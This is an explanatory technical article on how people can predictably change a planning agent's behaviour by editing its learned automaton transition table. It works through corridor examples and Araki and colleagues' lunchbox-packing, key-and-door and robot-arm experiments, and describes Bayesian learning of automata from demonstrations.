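# Editing learned automata and logical rules to change an agent's behaviour predictably

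## Automata, planning and what counts as a predictable edit

An artificial agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated car, needs a rule, called a policy, for choosing its next action from its present situation. Many learning methods produce a neural policy, which is stored in the weights of a neural network and has no separate list of rules for a person to read. Other methods derive the policy from a readable structure, such as a small automaton, a logical formula, a program or a decision tree. A person can inspect such a structure and change it by hand, without new training data. Such a change is called an edit.

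An agent that learns by imitating experts normally needs new demonstrations for each new task, and it copies the experts' mistakes. In *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) proposed to address both problems by having the agent learn its rules as an automaton, which a person can then correct. This helps only if the agent then follows the edit and otherwise behaves as before. Whether it does depends on how the automaton affects its choice of actions. In the simplest cases, a planner uses the automaton to choose them.

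### From an environment model to a policy

A planner is a procedure that computes a policy. To do so it needs an environment model, a description of how actions move the agent through the physical world. The usual form is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states s (for a robot on a grid, the cells it can occupy)
- a set of actions u
- the probability T(s′ | s, u) of landing in state s′ after action u in state s
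- a reward R(s, u) for taking action u in state s
- a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1

The discount γ makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.81. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible.

Value iteration is the standard way to find these values. It starts from any guess, say zero for every state, and repeats one update:

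V_new(s) = max over u of [ R(s, u) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, u) · V_old(s′) ]

The sum runs over all states s′. For each action, the bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states the action can lead to, and the update keeps the highest result. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021) describes this as a method of successive approximation, which converges to values that another update would not change.

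In a corridor of four cells, an agent earns 1 for stepping into cell 4, where the run ends, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first round of value iteration gives cell 3 the value 1 and leaves the others at 0. The second round gives cell 2 the value 0.9, the third gives cell 1 the value 0.81, and after that the values stop changing. The policy is the best action in each cell, which is always "right". If someone moves the reward to cell 1, rerunning the same rounds produces a policy that points left, without anyone having to collect examples of walking left.

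### Propositions and automata

A model of this kind has no memory, so the best action depends only on the present state. That makes it a poor fit for a rule such as "go to a, then b, and avoid o", because an agent midway between a and b should head for b if it has already been to a, and for a if it has not.

Araki and colleagues implemented this task as a kitchen on an 8 by 8 grid, with milk at a, cereal at b, and randomly placed chairs, tables and plants as o. A neural network that performs value iteration but keeps no record of progress visited both goals in the right order in 38.92% of 5,000 runs. In another 34.10% it went only to the cereal. When the researchers gave the network an automaton to plan with, the share of correct runs rose to 99.84%.

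The automaton works on propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the world that the agent can detect, such as "the agent is at the milk" or, for a robot arm, "the robot has grasped the sandwich". In the grid tasks, exactly one proposition holds in each cell, and an "empty" proposition covers the cells with nothing of interest. The agent detects propositions with location sensors or object detectors. If a detector mistakes cereal for milk, the automaton will advance in the wrong place, and editing its rules cannot make up for the bad detector.

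An automaton is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them when propositions become true. Its states record how far the task has got, and they are distinct from the agent's position in the world. For "go to a, then b, and avoid o", four automaton states are enough:

| Present automaton state | at a | at b | at o | at an empty cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 (a still to do) | S1 | S0 | T | S0 |
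| S1 (a done, b to do) | S1 | G | T | S1 |
| G (goal) | G | G | G | G |
| T (trap) | T | T | T | T |

Each entry is the next automaton state. The agent starts in S0. It moves to S1 when it reaches a, and from there to G, the goal state, when it reaches b, which completes the task. Reaching an obstacle leads to T, a trap state that represents a broken rule and that the automaton cannot leave. The rewards can be simple, positive for G and negative for T, because the table already gives the order of the errands.

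This is a simplified transition table. The full version gives a probability for every combination of present state, proposition and next state, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 numbers here. These are all 0 or 1 when the rule is certain, but a table learned from data can also hold fractions. If the entry for S0 and o gave T a probability of 0.9 and S0 a probability of 0.1, one obstacle in ten would carry no penalty, and a person could find that flaw by reading the table.

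Learned tables can be easy to read. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and planning with logical automata*, trained a model on demonstrations of this rule and inspected the table it learned. In S0, a led to S1 and b led back to S0. In S1, b led to the goal. In both states, o led to the trap. They could state the task from the table without looking at any runs.

### The same rule as a logical formula

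Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for rules about order and time. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and these tasks mostly use three of them. "Eventually p", written ♦p, means that p is true at some moment. "Always p", written □p, means that p is true at every moment. "p until q", written p U q, means that q becomes true at some moment and p is true at every moment before that.

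In LTL, "go to a, then b, and avoid o" becomes:

♦(a ∧ ♦b) ∧ □¬o

The inner part requires a moment at which the agent is at a and from which it will eventually be at b. The last part requires that the agent is never at o. Araki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Logical Options Framework*, treat these as two kinds of requirement, things that must happen and things that can never happen, and they handle the prohibitions as costs on the agent's movement. In the four-state table above, both kinds sit in the same automaton. (Strictly, "always not o" has no end, whereas an obstacle changes nothing once the automaton is in G. The run finishes at G, so the difference does not arise.)

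The formula is looser than the English sentence might suggest, since an agent that passes through b on its way to a, and then returns to b, satisfies it. The table also allows this, because b in S0 leads back to S0 without penalty. A stricter rule would forbid b before a, which can be written with "until" as ¬b U a. Adding that clause to the formula corresponds to changing one table entry, for b in S0, from S0 to T.

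Araki and colleagues wrote their tasks as LTL formulas and used the program SPOT to convert them to automata, from which they generated expert demonstrations. A person who wants to change a rule can therefore either rewrite the formula or alter the automaton's table directly.

### Combining the grid and the automaton

The environment model describes where the agent can go, and the automaton describes how far the task has got. Planning with both means combining them into a product model, where each situation consists of a grid cell and an automaton state. At each step, the agent moves to a new cell, the proposition at that cell becomes true, and the transition table gives the next automaton state.

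The kitchen has 8 × 8 = 64 cells and its automaton has 4 states, which makes 256 pairs of cell and state. The later papers define a situation as a triple of cell, proposition and automaton state, which would give 1,024 combinations, but each cell has one fixed proposition in a given kitchen, so only 256 of them can occur. With eight directions of movement, one round of value iteration compares 2,048 options. The number of pairs is the product of cells and automaton states, so it grows quickly when both increase. Another task in the 2019 paper, with keys and locked doors, has a 12 by 9 grid and a formula that translates to 33 automaton states, which makes 3,564 pairs. Araki and colleagues name poor scaling as a weakness of their method.

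A corridor of three cells shows what the pairing achieves. The left end is marked a, the right end is marked b, and the middle is empty. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. In the middle cell with automaton state S1, one step right completes the task, so the value is 1. The left end with S1 is one step further away, so its value is 0.9. In the middle cell with S0, the best move is left, which takes the agent to a and so to the left end with S1, giving a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The planner therefore moves the agent right from the middle cell in S1 and left from the same cell in S0, because the automaton state is part of the situation.

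Araki and colleagues use logical value iteration, a version of value iteration adapted to such pairs. As the corridor example shows, the transition table is one of the planner's inputs, so editing the table and rerunning the planner produces a new policy for all the pairs at once.

### Three tests for an edit

Making the agent in the corridor visit b and then a requires changing four table entries. In S0, b should lead to S1 and a back to S0; in S1, a should lead to G and b back to S1. Before running anything, a reader of the new table can predict that the agent will turn right from the middle cell, touch b, and then walk to a. Running the planner confirms this and gives the same values as before, mirrored.

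An edit is predictable if it passes three tests:

1. The intended change happens.
2. Nothing else changes.
3. A person could have stated both of these beforehand, from the structure alone.

The first is the easiest to measure. Researchers run the edited agent many times and count how often it performs the new task.

The requirement that nothing else changes needs a careful definition, since any new task brings new movements. An agent that now visits b first will also take a different route, which is part of the intended change. A side effect is a change that the edit was not meant to cause, such as cutting through obstacles or performing worse in situations that the edited rule does not cover. Detecting side effects requires comparing behaviour before and after the edit in those other situations, because an agent can have a high success rate on the new task and still behave worse elsewhere.

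An edit is predictable only if the engineer can foresee its effect, so trial and error doesn't count. An engineer who adjusts a reward until the robot happens to do the right thing may get the intended change, perhaps even without side effects, but could not have said in advance which reward value would work. The best evidence that an edit is predictable would be a prediction that someone wrote down before running the edited agent.

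Predicting the effect of an edit takes some work even in a four-state automaton. Suppose someone changes the entry for S1 and b from G to S1, so that visiting b no longer completes the task. G is then unreachable from every other state, so a visit to a earns nothing and every value in the corridor falls to zero. The agent has no reason to visit a, even though the row for S0 is unchanged. The planner passes values back through the whole automaton, so anyone predicting an edit's effect has to trace the same paths.

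The table alone does not determine whether the agent can complete its task. Suppose the stricter rule applies, so that b before a leads to the trap, and the corridor has a fourth cell to the right of b. An agent that starts there has to cross b to get to a. Under the original table it crosses b, turns at a and comes back. Under the edited table it can never finish. Any move across b would bring the penalty for the trap, and the remaining moves all have value zero, so its behaviour depends on how the planner breaks ties. The prediction that the agent will not enter b before a is correct, but the prediction that it will still complete the task is wrong because of the map, which the edit did not change. A claim that an edit was predictable should therefore specify whether the prediction was that the agent would obey a rule, complete a task or take a particular route.

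The format restricts which edits are possible. According to the notes for a talk on the method, *Learning to Plan with Logical Automata*, a person can redirect transitions among the existing automaton states and propositions but cannot add new ones. For example, if the agent has no detector for juice, editing the table cannot make it fetch juice.

Araki and colleagues used the word "manipulable" for this property in their papers from 2019 to 2021. Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2020) defined it as a human user's ability to predictably change learned behaviour by changing the automaton's transitions. Their definition does not mention side effects.

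### Rules that an agent plans with, and descriptions of an agent

In all the examples so far, the planner uses the table to choose actions, so editing the table changes the agent's behaviour. But an agent can learn an accurate table without using it to choose actions. In the kitchen experiment, the researchers also tested a network that learned a transition table as a separate output but chose its actions without it, passing values between automaton states through a different computation. Before any edit, this network got the order right in 99.20% of runs, compared with 99.84% for the network that planned with the table.

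Araki and colleagues edited the learned tables of two agents in a lunchbox-packing task. The agent that planned with its table took up the new task. The other kept attempting the old one, because its table only described the task, and the edit made that description false. A user could not have told from the success rates or the tables which agent could be corrected by hand.

Researchers can extract an automaton from a trained neural policy to explain it. Editing that automaton changes what the agent does only if the automaton then replaces the policy in choosing actions.

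## Changing what a lunchbox-packing robot picks up

In the lunchbox task, a robot arm picks up a sandwich or a burger, drops it into a lunchbox, and then does the same with a banana. Araki and colleagues trained an agent called a Logic-based Value Iteration Network (LVIN) on demonstrations of this task. They then changed what it packed by editing a few entries in its learned transition table.

The simulated version takes place on an 18 by 7 grid. The propositions are a for the sandwich, b for the burger, c for the banana, d for the lunchbox and o for an obstacle, plus "empty". Proposition a means that the robot has grasped the sandwich. The researchers assume that this happens whenever the hand reaches the sandwich's cell, because a pre-programmed routine does the grasping. Proposition d means that the robot has dropped whatever it was holding into the lunchbox. As an LTL formula, the task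 is:

♦((a ∨ b) ∧ ♦(d ∧ ♦(c ∧ ♦d))) ∧ □¬o

The robot's automaton has six states. The robot needs a sandwich or a burger in S0, the lunchbox in S1, the banana in S2, and the lunchbox again in S3. The other two states are the goal G and the trap T. The grid does not record what the hand is holding, so only the automaton state shows whether the hand is empty or holding a sandwich.

### What the network is given and what it learns

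The training data are expert runs that the researchers generated with a shortest-path algorithm on many grids with randomly placed objects and obstacles. Each step of a run lists the agent's position, the proposition that holds there, the current automaton state and the expert's action. The network also receives a map of which proposition holds in which cell. A 2018 poster by Araki and colleagues also lists the assumption that the number of automaton states is known.

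The automaton state comes from a component the researchers call a logic oracle, which reports the stage the run has reached at each training step. They argued that this is a modest requirement. A self-driving car, for example, could use GPS to check whether it has reached home or school, whereas a full transition table is often hard to write out. In their later paper, *Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans from Demonstrations* (2020), Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues called these labels almost equivalent to knowing the automaton in advance, and introduced a method that doesn't need them. In the 2019 experiment, the network had to learn how the stages connect, but the researchers supplied the number of stages and the stage of every training step.

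The network uses these data to learn how each action moves the agent, the reward for each situation, and the transition table. Training adjusts all three to reduce two measures of error, called losses.

At each step in the data, the table gives a probability to every possible next automaton state. One loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the state that came next. If the table gives S1 a probability of 0.5 after the sandwich in S0, and S1 does follow, the loss for that step is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

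The other loss applies the same measure to actions. The network plans and converts the values of the eight possible moves into probabilities, and the loss is large wherever the expert's move has a low probability. Because planning uses the table, this loss also affects the table's entries, which matters for entries that the demonstrations never use.

Neither loss requires an accurate model of the environment. Araki and colleagues expected some errors in the learned movements and rewards and accepted them as long as planning still led to the expert's actions.

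### Planning through the transition table

LVIN builds on *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which put a planner inside a neural network so that training could adjust the planner's inputs along with everything else. The design relies on the fact that value iteration on a grid can be computed with the operations of image-processing networks. An agent on a grid moves only to neighbouring cells, so the sum over next cells covers a small window around the present one. A convolution computes this kind of sum by sliding a small set of weights across the map and adding up the weighted values at each position. With one set of weights for each action, the network gets a value for every move from every cell, and max-pooling keeps the highest value for each cell. Repeating these steps k times gives a network with k layers.

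On its own, such a network has no record of progress, and on the lunchbox task it did not complete a single one of 1,000 runs. LVIN gives each automaton state its own map of values, which makes six maps for the lunchbox, and connects them through the transition table. The maps share one set of movement weights, because the stage of the task does not change how the hand moves. In the version by Araki and colleagues from 2021, a round of logical value iteration has three lines:

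1. Q(s, f, u) = R(s, f, u) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, u) · V(s′, f)
2. V̂(s, f) = max over u of Q(s, f, u)
3. V(s, f) = Σ TM(f′ | f, M(s)) · V̂(s, f′)

Here, s is a cell, u an action, f an automaton state, M(s) the proposition at cell s, and TM the transition table. The sum in line 1 runs over next cells s′, and the sum in line 3 runs over next automaton states f′.

Line 1 is ordinary value iteration within one map. The automaton state f is the same on both sides, so the agent moves but the task does not advance.

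Line 2 keeps the value of the best move. This value, V̂, is provisional because it does not yet account for what happens to the task in cell s.

Line 3 does that by passing values between the maps. It looks up the proposition at cell s, reads the next automaton state from the table, and takes the provisional value of the same cell in that state's map. If the table holds fractions, line 3 averages the values from the maps, weighted by those fractions. In an empty cell, neither the automaton state nor the value changes, so the training algorithm skips those cells.

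In the lunchbox grid's table, picking up the sandwich in S0 leads to S1 with probability 1. Line 3 therefore sets the value of the sandwich's cell in map S0 to that cell's value in map S1, where the robot has the sandwich in hand and still has to reach the lunchbox. The sandwich is worth approaching only because of this link, so redirecting the link changes where the planner sends the hand.

After training, the agent also uses the table to track its progress, according to the 2018 workshop version by Araki and colleagues. Given only the starting automaton state, it picks the best action for its current state, uses the table to predict the next state, and repeats. Editing the table therefore changes both the plan and the record of progress, so the two stay consistent.

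### A corridor with a sandwich and a burger

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is small enough to work through by hand. The sandwich is in cell 0 and the burger is in cell 3. The agent starts in cell 1 and can step left or right. The task is to pick up either item, so picking up either one in S0 leads to G. The discount is 0.9, moves give no reward, and every cell in the map for G has the value 1.

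Line 3 copies the value 1 from map G to the two cells with food, so V(0, S0) = 1 and V(3, S0) = 1. Cell 2 is worth 0.9 because it is one step from the burger. From cell 1, a step left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and a step right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agent moves left and takes the sandwich.

A user who wants the burger can change the entry for S0 and the sandwich from G to S0. Line 3 then gives cell 0 its own provisional value in map S0, which is the value of walking on from there with nothing achieved. The burger is three steps away, so that value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. From cell 1, a step left is now worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561 and a step right is still worth 0.81, so the agent goes right.

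| Value in map S0 | Cell 0 (sandwich) | Cell 1 (start) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (burger) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After the edit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The values of cells 2, 3 and 4 do not change. An agent that starts in cell 2 still goes to the burger after the edit, so a person could have predicted which starting points the edit would affect.

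The effect of an edit is harder to predict when it moves only part of the probability. If the user lowers the probability of G from 1 to 0.7 and gives the other 0.3 to S0, a step left from cell 1 is worth about 0.83. That is still more than 0.81, so the agent keeps going for the sandwich. It changes its choice only when the probability falls to about 0.63. An edit in the right direction can therefore have no visible effect, and finding the threshold requires knowing the map and the discount. Araki and colleagues avoided this problem in the lunchbox task by moving the whole probability from one state to another.

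### Ignoring an object and forbidding it

The user could also have made the sandwich lead to the trap state. If the trap had a value of −1, a step left from cell 1 would be worth −0.9, so the agent would turn right. In this corridor, that is the same route it takes when the sandwich leads back to S0.

The two edits produce different behaviour when the sandwich is in cell 2, between the agent and the burger. If the sandwich leads back to S0, cell 2 is worth 0.9 because the burger is one step further on. A step right from cell 1 is then worth 0.81, and the agent walks over the sandwich to the burger. If the sandwich leads to the trap, the same step is worth −0.9, so the agent stays on the left side of the corridor and never gets the burger. With a second row of empty cells above the corridor, it could go up, across and down again. This route takes four steps instead of two, so setting off would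 be worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. An agent that only ignores the sandwich would take the direct route.

A transition back to the present state therefore means "this does not count", and a transition to the trap means "never do this". In the lunchbox task, the researchers used the weaker kind, which suits a customer who likes sandwiches better than burgers. It would not suit a customer with an allergy to something in the burger, because it does not make the planner keep the hand away from the burger's cell. It may not always suit the first customer either. The task assumes that the hand grasps any food whose cell it reaches, so a path that crosses the burger could end with the burger in the hand and the automaton still in S0. The simulation cannot represent that situation.

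Forbidding carries a different risk, since it can make the task impossible on some maps. Araki and colleagues did use the trap for a later task with a locked cabinet. They wanted the robot to fetch the key before checking the cabinet, so they sent "check the cabinet" to the trap in the initial state to make the robot avoid it.

### Three edits to the lunchbox rule

The researchers wrote down three new tasks and changed the learned table to match each one. The table below lists every transition they redirected. For each line, they changed a 1 to 0 and a 0 to 1 in the learned table.

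| New task | Automaton state | Proposition | Next state under the old rule | Next state after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich, then banana | S0 | burger | S1 | S0 |
| Burger, then banana | S0 | sandwich | S1 | S0 |
| Banana, then sandwich or burger | S0 | sandwich | S1 | S0 |
| | S0 | burger | S1 | S0 |
| | S0 | banana | S0 | S1 |
| | S2 | sandwich | S2 | S3 |
| | S2 | burger | S2 | S3 |
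| | S2 | banana | S3 | S2 |

Each of the two preference edits redirects one transition. For "sandwich, then banana", picking up the burger in S0 no longer advances the task, and everything after S0 stays the same.

The banana-first edit redirects six transitions. In S0, only picking up the banana now leads to S1. In S2, where the robot used to need the banana, it now needs the sandwich or the burger. S1 and S3 stay the same because in both the robot has to put what it is holding into the lunchbox, and proposition d does not depend on which food that is. If the designers had used separate propositions for "sandwich in the lunchbox" and "banana in the lunchbox", those two states would have needed edits too.

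The number of automaton states limits what a user can ask for. A shorter task such as "banana only" fits easily. The banana would lead from S0 to S1, the sandwich and burger would lead back to S0, and the lunchbox would lead from S1 straight to G. "Sandwich, then burger, then banana" has six stages and does not fit in a table with only four stages. Packing the banana and one other item in whichever order is quicker does not fit either, since the automaton would need separate states to record which of them is already in the box.

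### The same edits without planning

As a control, the researchers used a convolutional network (CNN) of the kind that had learned a table in the kitchen without planning with it. It had the same training data and the same map of values for each automaton state. Instead of using line 3 to pass values between maps, it computed a weighted sum at each cell of the propositions there and the cell's values in all six maps, with weights learned from the experts' actions.

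Both networks' tables predicted the next automaton state with 100% accuracy on the original lunchbox task. LVIN completed the task in 83.2% of 1,000 simulated runs, and the CNN in 71.9%. The researchers then made the same edits to both tables, and also trained fresh copies of both networks directly on demonstrations of the new tasks.

| New task | Measure over 1,000 runs | LVIN, trained on the new task | CNN, trained on the new task | LVIN, edited | CNN, edited |
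|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich, then banana | Sandwich-to-burger ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| Burger, then banana | Burger-to-sandwich ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| Banana, then sandwich or burger | Success rate | 89.8% | 90.6% | 95.0% | 1.1% |

The result is clearest for banana-first, where the edited LVIN succeeded in 95.0% of runs and the edited CNN in 1.1%. A CNN trained on this task reached 90.6%, so inability to learn the task does not explain the edited CNN's failure.

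The edited LVIN also outperformed the LVIN trained on the new task by about five percentage points. With 1,000 runs for each, chance in the runs alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but two training sessions can easily produce networks of somewhat different quality. The researchers describe the two LVINs as equivalent, which is fair when the question is whether editing can replace retraining.

The paper does not explain why the edited agent succeeded more often at the new task (95.0%) than the unedited one did at the old task (83.2%). Errors in the learned table probably did not cause the lower score, because a version of LVIN with the correct table written in by hand also scored 83.2% on the old task. That points to the learned movements, the rewards or the number of planning rounds. Whatever the weakness was, the edit changed how often it made the agent fail, and a person could not have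 predicted that by reading the table.

The evidence for the two preference edits is weaker, because the researchers reported only a choice ratio. The figures make sense only as the share of choices that went to the requested item, although the label suggests a comparison of sandwiches with burgers. The CNN's results fit this reading. Its shares of sandwiches in one test (0.58) and burgers in the other (0.43) add up to about 1, as expected if it chose between the two foods the same way in both tests, regardless of the edits.

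A choice ratio does not show whether the agent finished the job. An agent that picked up the sandwich every time and then hit an obstacle every time would score 1.0. Side effects of an edit could appear in whether the sandwich reached the lunchbox, whether the banana followed, and how often the agent hit something on the way, but the ratio measures none of these. It also doesn't show how the researchers counted a run in which the hand crossed the burger's cell before reaching the sandwich. For the two preference edits, the simulation therefore shows that the intended change happened, but not whether anything else changed.

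In an earlier test with the same design, reported in the 2018 workshop version, Araki and colleagues edited the kitchen agent's table so that it would fetch the cereal before the milk. The edited LVIN succeeded in 99.8% of runs, close to the 99.7% of an LVIN trained on the new order. The edited CNN succeeded in 6.3%. Some of those successes may be accidental, since an agent that happens to cross the cereal on its way to the milk satisfies the new rule.

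Both tests come from the same research group. Three limited searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no repeat of this comparison between an edited agent and a control whose equally accurate table is unused, though they could have missed one. The closest recent work they found was *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), which learns a state machine from demonstrations and uses it to guide a robot. The machine proposes a coarse action, and a neural network trained on the demonstrations makes it precise. An edit to the machine would affect the robot only through the network, so a control like the CNN would help show how much of the robot's behaviour comes from each.

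### Trials on the robot arm

The researchers also ran the original rule and the three edited ones on a real robot, a Jaco arm with six degrees of freedom and a three-fingered hand. A motion-capture system tracked the hand, a plastic sandwich, burger and banana, and the lunchbox, and software converted their positions to grid cells. The LVIN, which had been trained only on simulated data, planned a path on the grid, and a separate motion planner moved the arm along it.

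| Rule | Successful trials | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | banana slipped out of the hand (2) |
| Sandwich, then banana | 19 of 20 | banana slipped out of the hand (1) |
| Burger, then banana | 18 of 20 | banana slipped out of the hand (1), bad path (1) |
| Banana, then sandwich or burger | 20 of 20 | none |

Five of the 80 trials failed. In four of them the robot dropped a banana, which had nothing to do with the rules. In the fifth, which ran under an edited rule, the network produced a bad path.

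These trials cover some of what the choice ratios leave out, because the arm had to carry out the whole plan. It did so in 37 of 40 trials for the two preference edits. But 20 trials without a planning error are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, so the trials could miss a moderate side effect. They also had no control, because only the LVIN ran on the arm.

In the 2021 paper, Araki and colleagues repeated the lunchbox edits on the arm with a model that had learned its table without the stage labels. The arm succeeded in 78 of 80 trials, and they attributed both failures to the hardware. Leech, a member of the same group, calls the lunchbox a proof of concept in his 2019 thesis, *Explainable machine learning for task planning in robotics*. His second application, searching cabinets for a possible explosive device, is more complex.

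### Entries that no demonstration covered

Editing one transition can make the agent use others that it didn't use before, so the edit's effect may depend on entries nobody checked. This caused no visible trouble in the lunchbox task, but the key-and-door task shows how it could.

In that task, the agent has to collect four keys, pass through four doors and reach a goal. The rule forbids passing through a door before picking up its key. The layout of the rooms, not the rule, fixes the order of the keys, and every expert run collects them in the order A, D, B, C. As a result, the experts visit only six of the rule's 33 automaton states, and LVIN learns a table with seven states, including the trap.

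The training algorithm rescales the table so that the probabilities for each combination of state and proposition add up to 1. The network therefore has to assign some next state to every combination, even those that no expert encountered. For these, the loss on the next automaton state provides no information, so the entry depends only on what the loss on actions favours. Araki and colleagues found wrong entries in the learned table, all for transitions that the demonstrations did not contain.

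For instance, once the agent has keys A and D, walking through door B without its key should lead to the trap, but the learned table sends the agent back to the initial state. By line 3, the planner then treats the forbidden door as a loss of progress rather than a broken rule. Starting over loses enough progress that the agent never walked through door B without the key, and it succeeded in all 1,000 test runs. The table's accuracy was also 100%, presumably because the test data contain only the kinds of transition that experts make. But any later edit that raises the values in the map for the initial state would also raise the value of walking through door B without the key, even though the edit would change neither the door nor the state in which the agent meets it.

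Other entries look sensible but are wrong. In the initial state, the learned table sends keys B, C and D to the trap, which suggests that key A has to come first, but the rule doesn't require that. The table could not have had the correct entry for key B anyway, because none of its seven states stands for "has key B but not key A". This makes no difference on the training map, where the other keys are out of reach at that point, but if someone put key B in the first room, the agent would avoid it.

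An edit can expose a wrong guess in the table. Suppose the corridor is one cell longer, with the sandwich in cell 0, the agent in cell 3, the burger in cell 4 and a banana in cell 5. All the experts start between the sandwich and the burger and take one of them, so no demonstration includes picking up the banana in S0. After that pickup, the automaton should stay in S0, but suppose the table sends it to G. Before any edit, this error has no effect because the agent takes the burger, which is one step away.

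The user now wants only the sandwich, and changes the burger's entry to lead back to S0. The burger's cell is then worth 0.9 because of the banana behind it, so a step right from cell 3 is worth 0.81. A step left, towards the sandwich three cells away, is worth 0.729, so the agent walks over the burger and takes the banana. The edit was correct, but the prediction failed because of a wrong entry that the user had no reason to check. If the user had changed the burger's entry to lead to the trap, the agent would have gone left to the sandwich, and the wrong entry would have gone unnoticed until another edit or map exposed it.

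A person who has only the finished table cannot tell these guesses from learned entries, because both can appear as a plain 1. Araki and colleagues knew the demonstrations, so they could shade in grey the propositions that the agent never encountered in a given state. The 2021 version makes this easier because its plots show the model's certainty about each transition and leave most of the unseen ones in the key-and-door task blank. With the 2019 model, someone planning an edit would need a count of how often each combination of state and proposition occurred in training, and would have to check the entries for every object that the new route might reach.

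## Automata learned from recordings alone: driving, cabinet and dungeon tasks

The lunchbox agent learned its table with a label for the current automaton state at every training step. Ordinary recordings of a task lack such labels, so in 2020 Araki and colleagues introduced a learner that infers the automaton states, and how many there are, from the recordings. They tested it on the lunchbox task, three simple errand tasks, and three harder tasks in which an agent drives a car, opens a cabinet or gets through a dungeon of locked doors.

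The recordings list only positions and actions. The learner also has a map of which proposition holds in each cell, and a correct model of how each action moves the agent, which the 2019 network had to learn. It has to find the number of automaton states, the transition table, and a reward for each automaton state.

### Inferring states that nobody recorded

Positions and actions can reveal a hidden state. In the corridor with a at the left end, b at the right end and an empty middle, an expert who starts in the middle and has to visit a and then b steps left, comes back, and steps right. A rule without memory gives "left" the same probability p on both visits to the middle cell, so it gives left and then right a probability of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If reaching a moves the automaton from S0 to S1, and the policy takes the best move in each state with probability 0.9, the same two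 moves have probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The recording is therefore more likely under the two-state rule.

Araki and colleagues built this idea into a hidden Markov model, a model of a sequence in which an unseen state changes from step to step and affects what an observer can see. The unseen state here is the automaton state. The model describes how a recording could come about:

1. Draw the number of automaton states.
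2. Draw a transition table of that size and a reward for each automaton state.
3. Run logical value iteration, the planner from the lunchbox task, to turn the table and rewards into a policy.
4. At each step, draw an action from the policy, move the agent, look up the proposition in its new cell, and draw the next automaton state from the table.

Learning means working backwards from the recordings to the tables that would probably have produced them. Bayesian inference does this by giving each candidate a starting weight, called a prior, and updating it by how well the candidate explains the data. The result is a probability distribution over candidates, the posterior. Calculating it exactly is impractical here, so the researchers used variational inference. They took a simpler distribution q with adjustable settings, and changed the settings to bring q as close as possible to the posterior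 p. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log(q / p) over draws from q

It is zero when the two distributions agree. After training, the researchers keep the number of states that has the largest weight, along with its table and rewards.

### A starting guess and built-in assumptions

A search of this kind can get stuck on a poor table that no small change improves. To give the search a good starting point, Araki and colleagues used spectral learning, which considers only the order of propositions. It reduces each recording to a string such as "eaeeb", where e stands for an empty cell. It then builds a large grid of numbers from the strings, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the share of recordings whose string is that beginning followed by that ending.

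Two beginnings that leave the automaton in the same state allow the same endings in the same proportions, so their rows are multiples of each other. The rank of the matrix, which is its number of independent rows, therefore equals the number of automaton states. The researchers approximated the matrix with 4 states, then 5, and so on up to twice the number of propositions. In every task, the error fell by a factor of ten to a hundred when they reached the correct number of states.

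They turned this drop into a starting weight of −log(c_F / c_{F−1}) for F states, where c_F is the error with F states. If a further state cuts the error from 1 to 0.01, its weight is 4.6, and if the next one cuts it only to 0.009, the weight is 0.1. (The 2021 version of the paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would make these weights negative.)

Experts avoid obstacles, so no string contains one, and spectral learning cannot discover that obstacles are bad. The detours in the recordings offer some evidence, and the researchers added assumptions of their own:

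- The automaton has one initial state, one goal state and one trap state.
- The goal and the trap lead back to themselves.
- Obstacles lead to the trap.
- An empty cell leaves the automaton state unchanged.
- Probabilities near 0 or 1 are more likely than fractions.
- The goal has a positive reward and the trap a negative one.

Most of these are only starting weights, which enough contrary data could override, but they still affect what a reader can conclude from the finished table. For example, the entry that sends obstacles to the trap looks learned, but the researchers had strongly favoured it from the start.

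### Success rates and training times

As a baseline, Araki and colleagues trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that keeps a running memory as it reads a sequence, on 7 to 30 times as many recordings. The success rates below come from their 2021 paper, and the training times from a 2020 supplement by Araki, Vodrahalli and colleagues, *Additional Investigations of Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Learning of Rules and Plans*.

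| Task | Recordings (automaton learner / LSTM) | Test success, automaton learner | Test success, LSTM | Training time, automaton learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a, then b | 500 / 15,000 | 99.97% | 64.00% | 1.35 hours |
| Lunchbox | 500 / 9,000 | 99.94% | 82.44% | 3.94 hours |
| Driving | 500 / 6,000 | 100% | 58.60% | 13.77 hours |
| Cabinet | 550 / 6,000 | 100% | 89.58% | 33.24 hours |
| Dungeon | 800 / 6,000 | 100% | 0% | 179.97 hours |

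Training on the dungeon task took seven and a half days on a desktop machine with one graphics card. Training is slow partly because the learner must plan with a candidate table to find out how well it explains the recordings.

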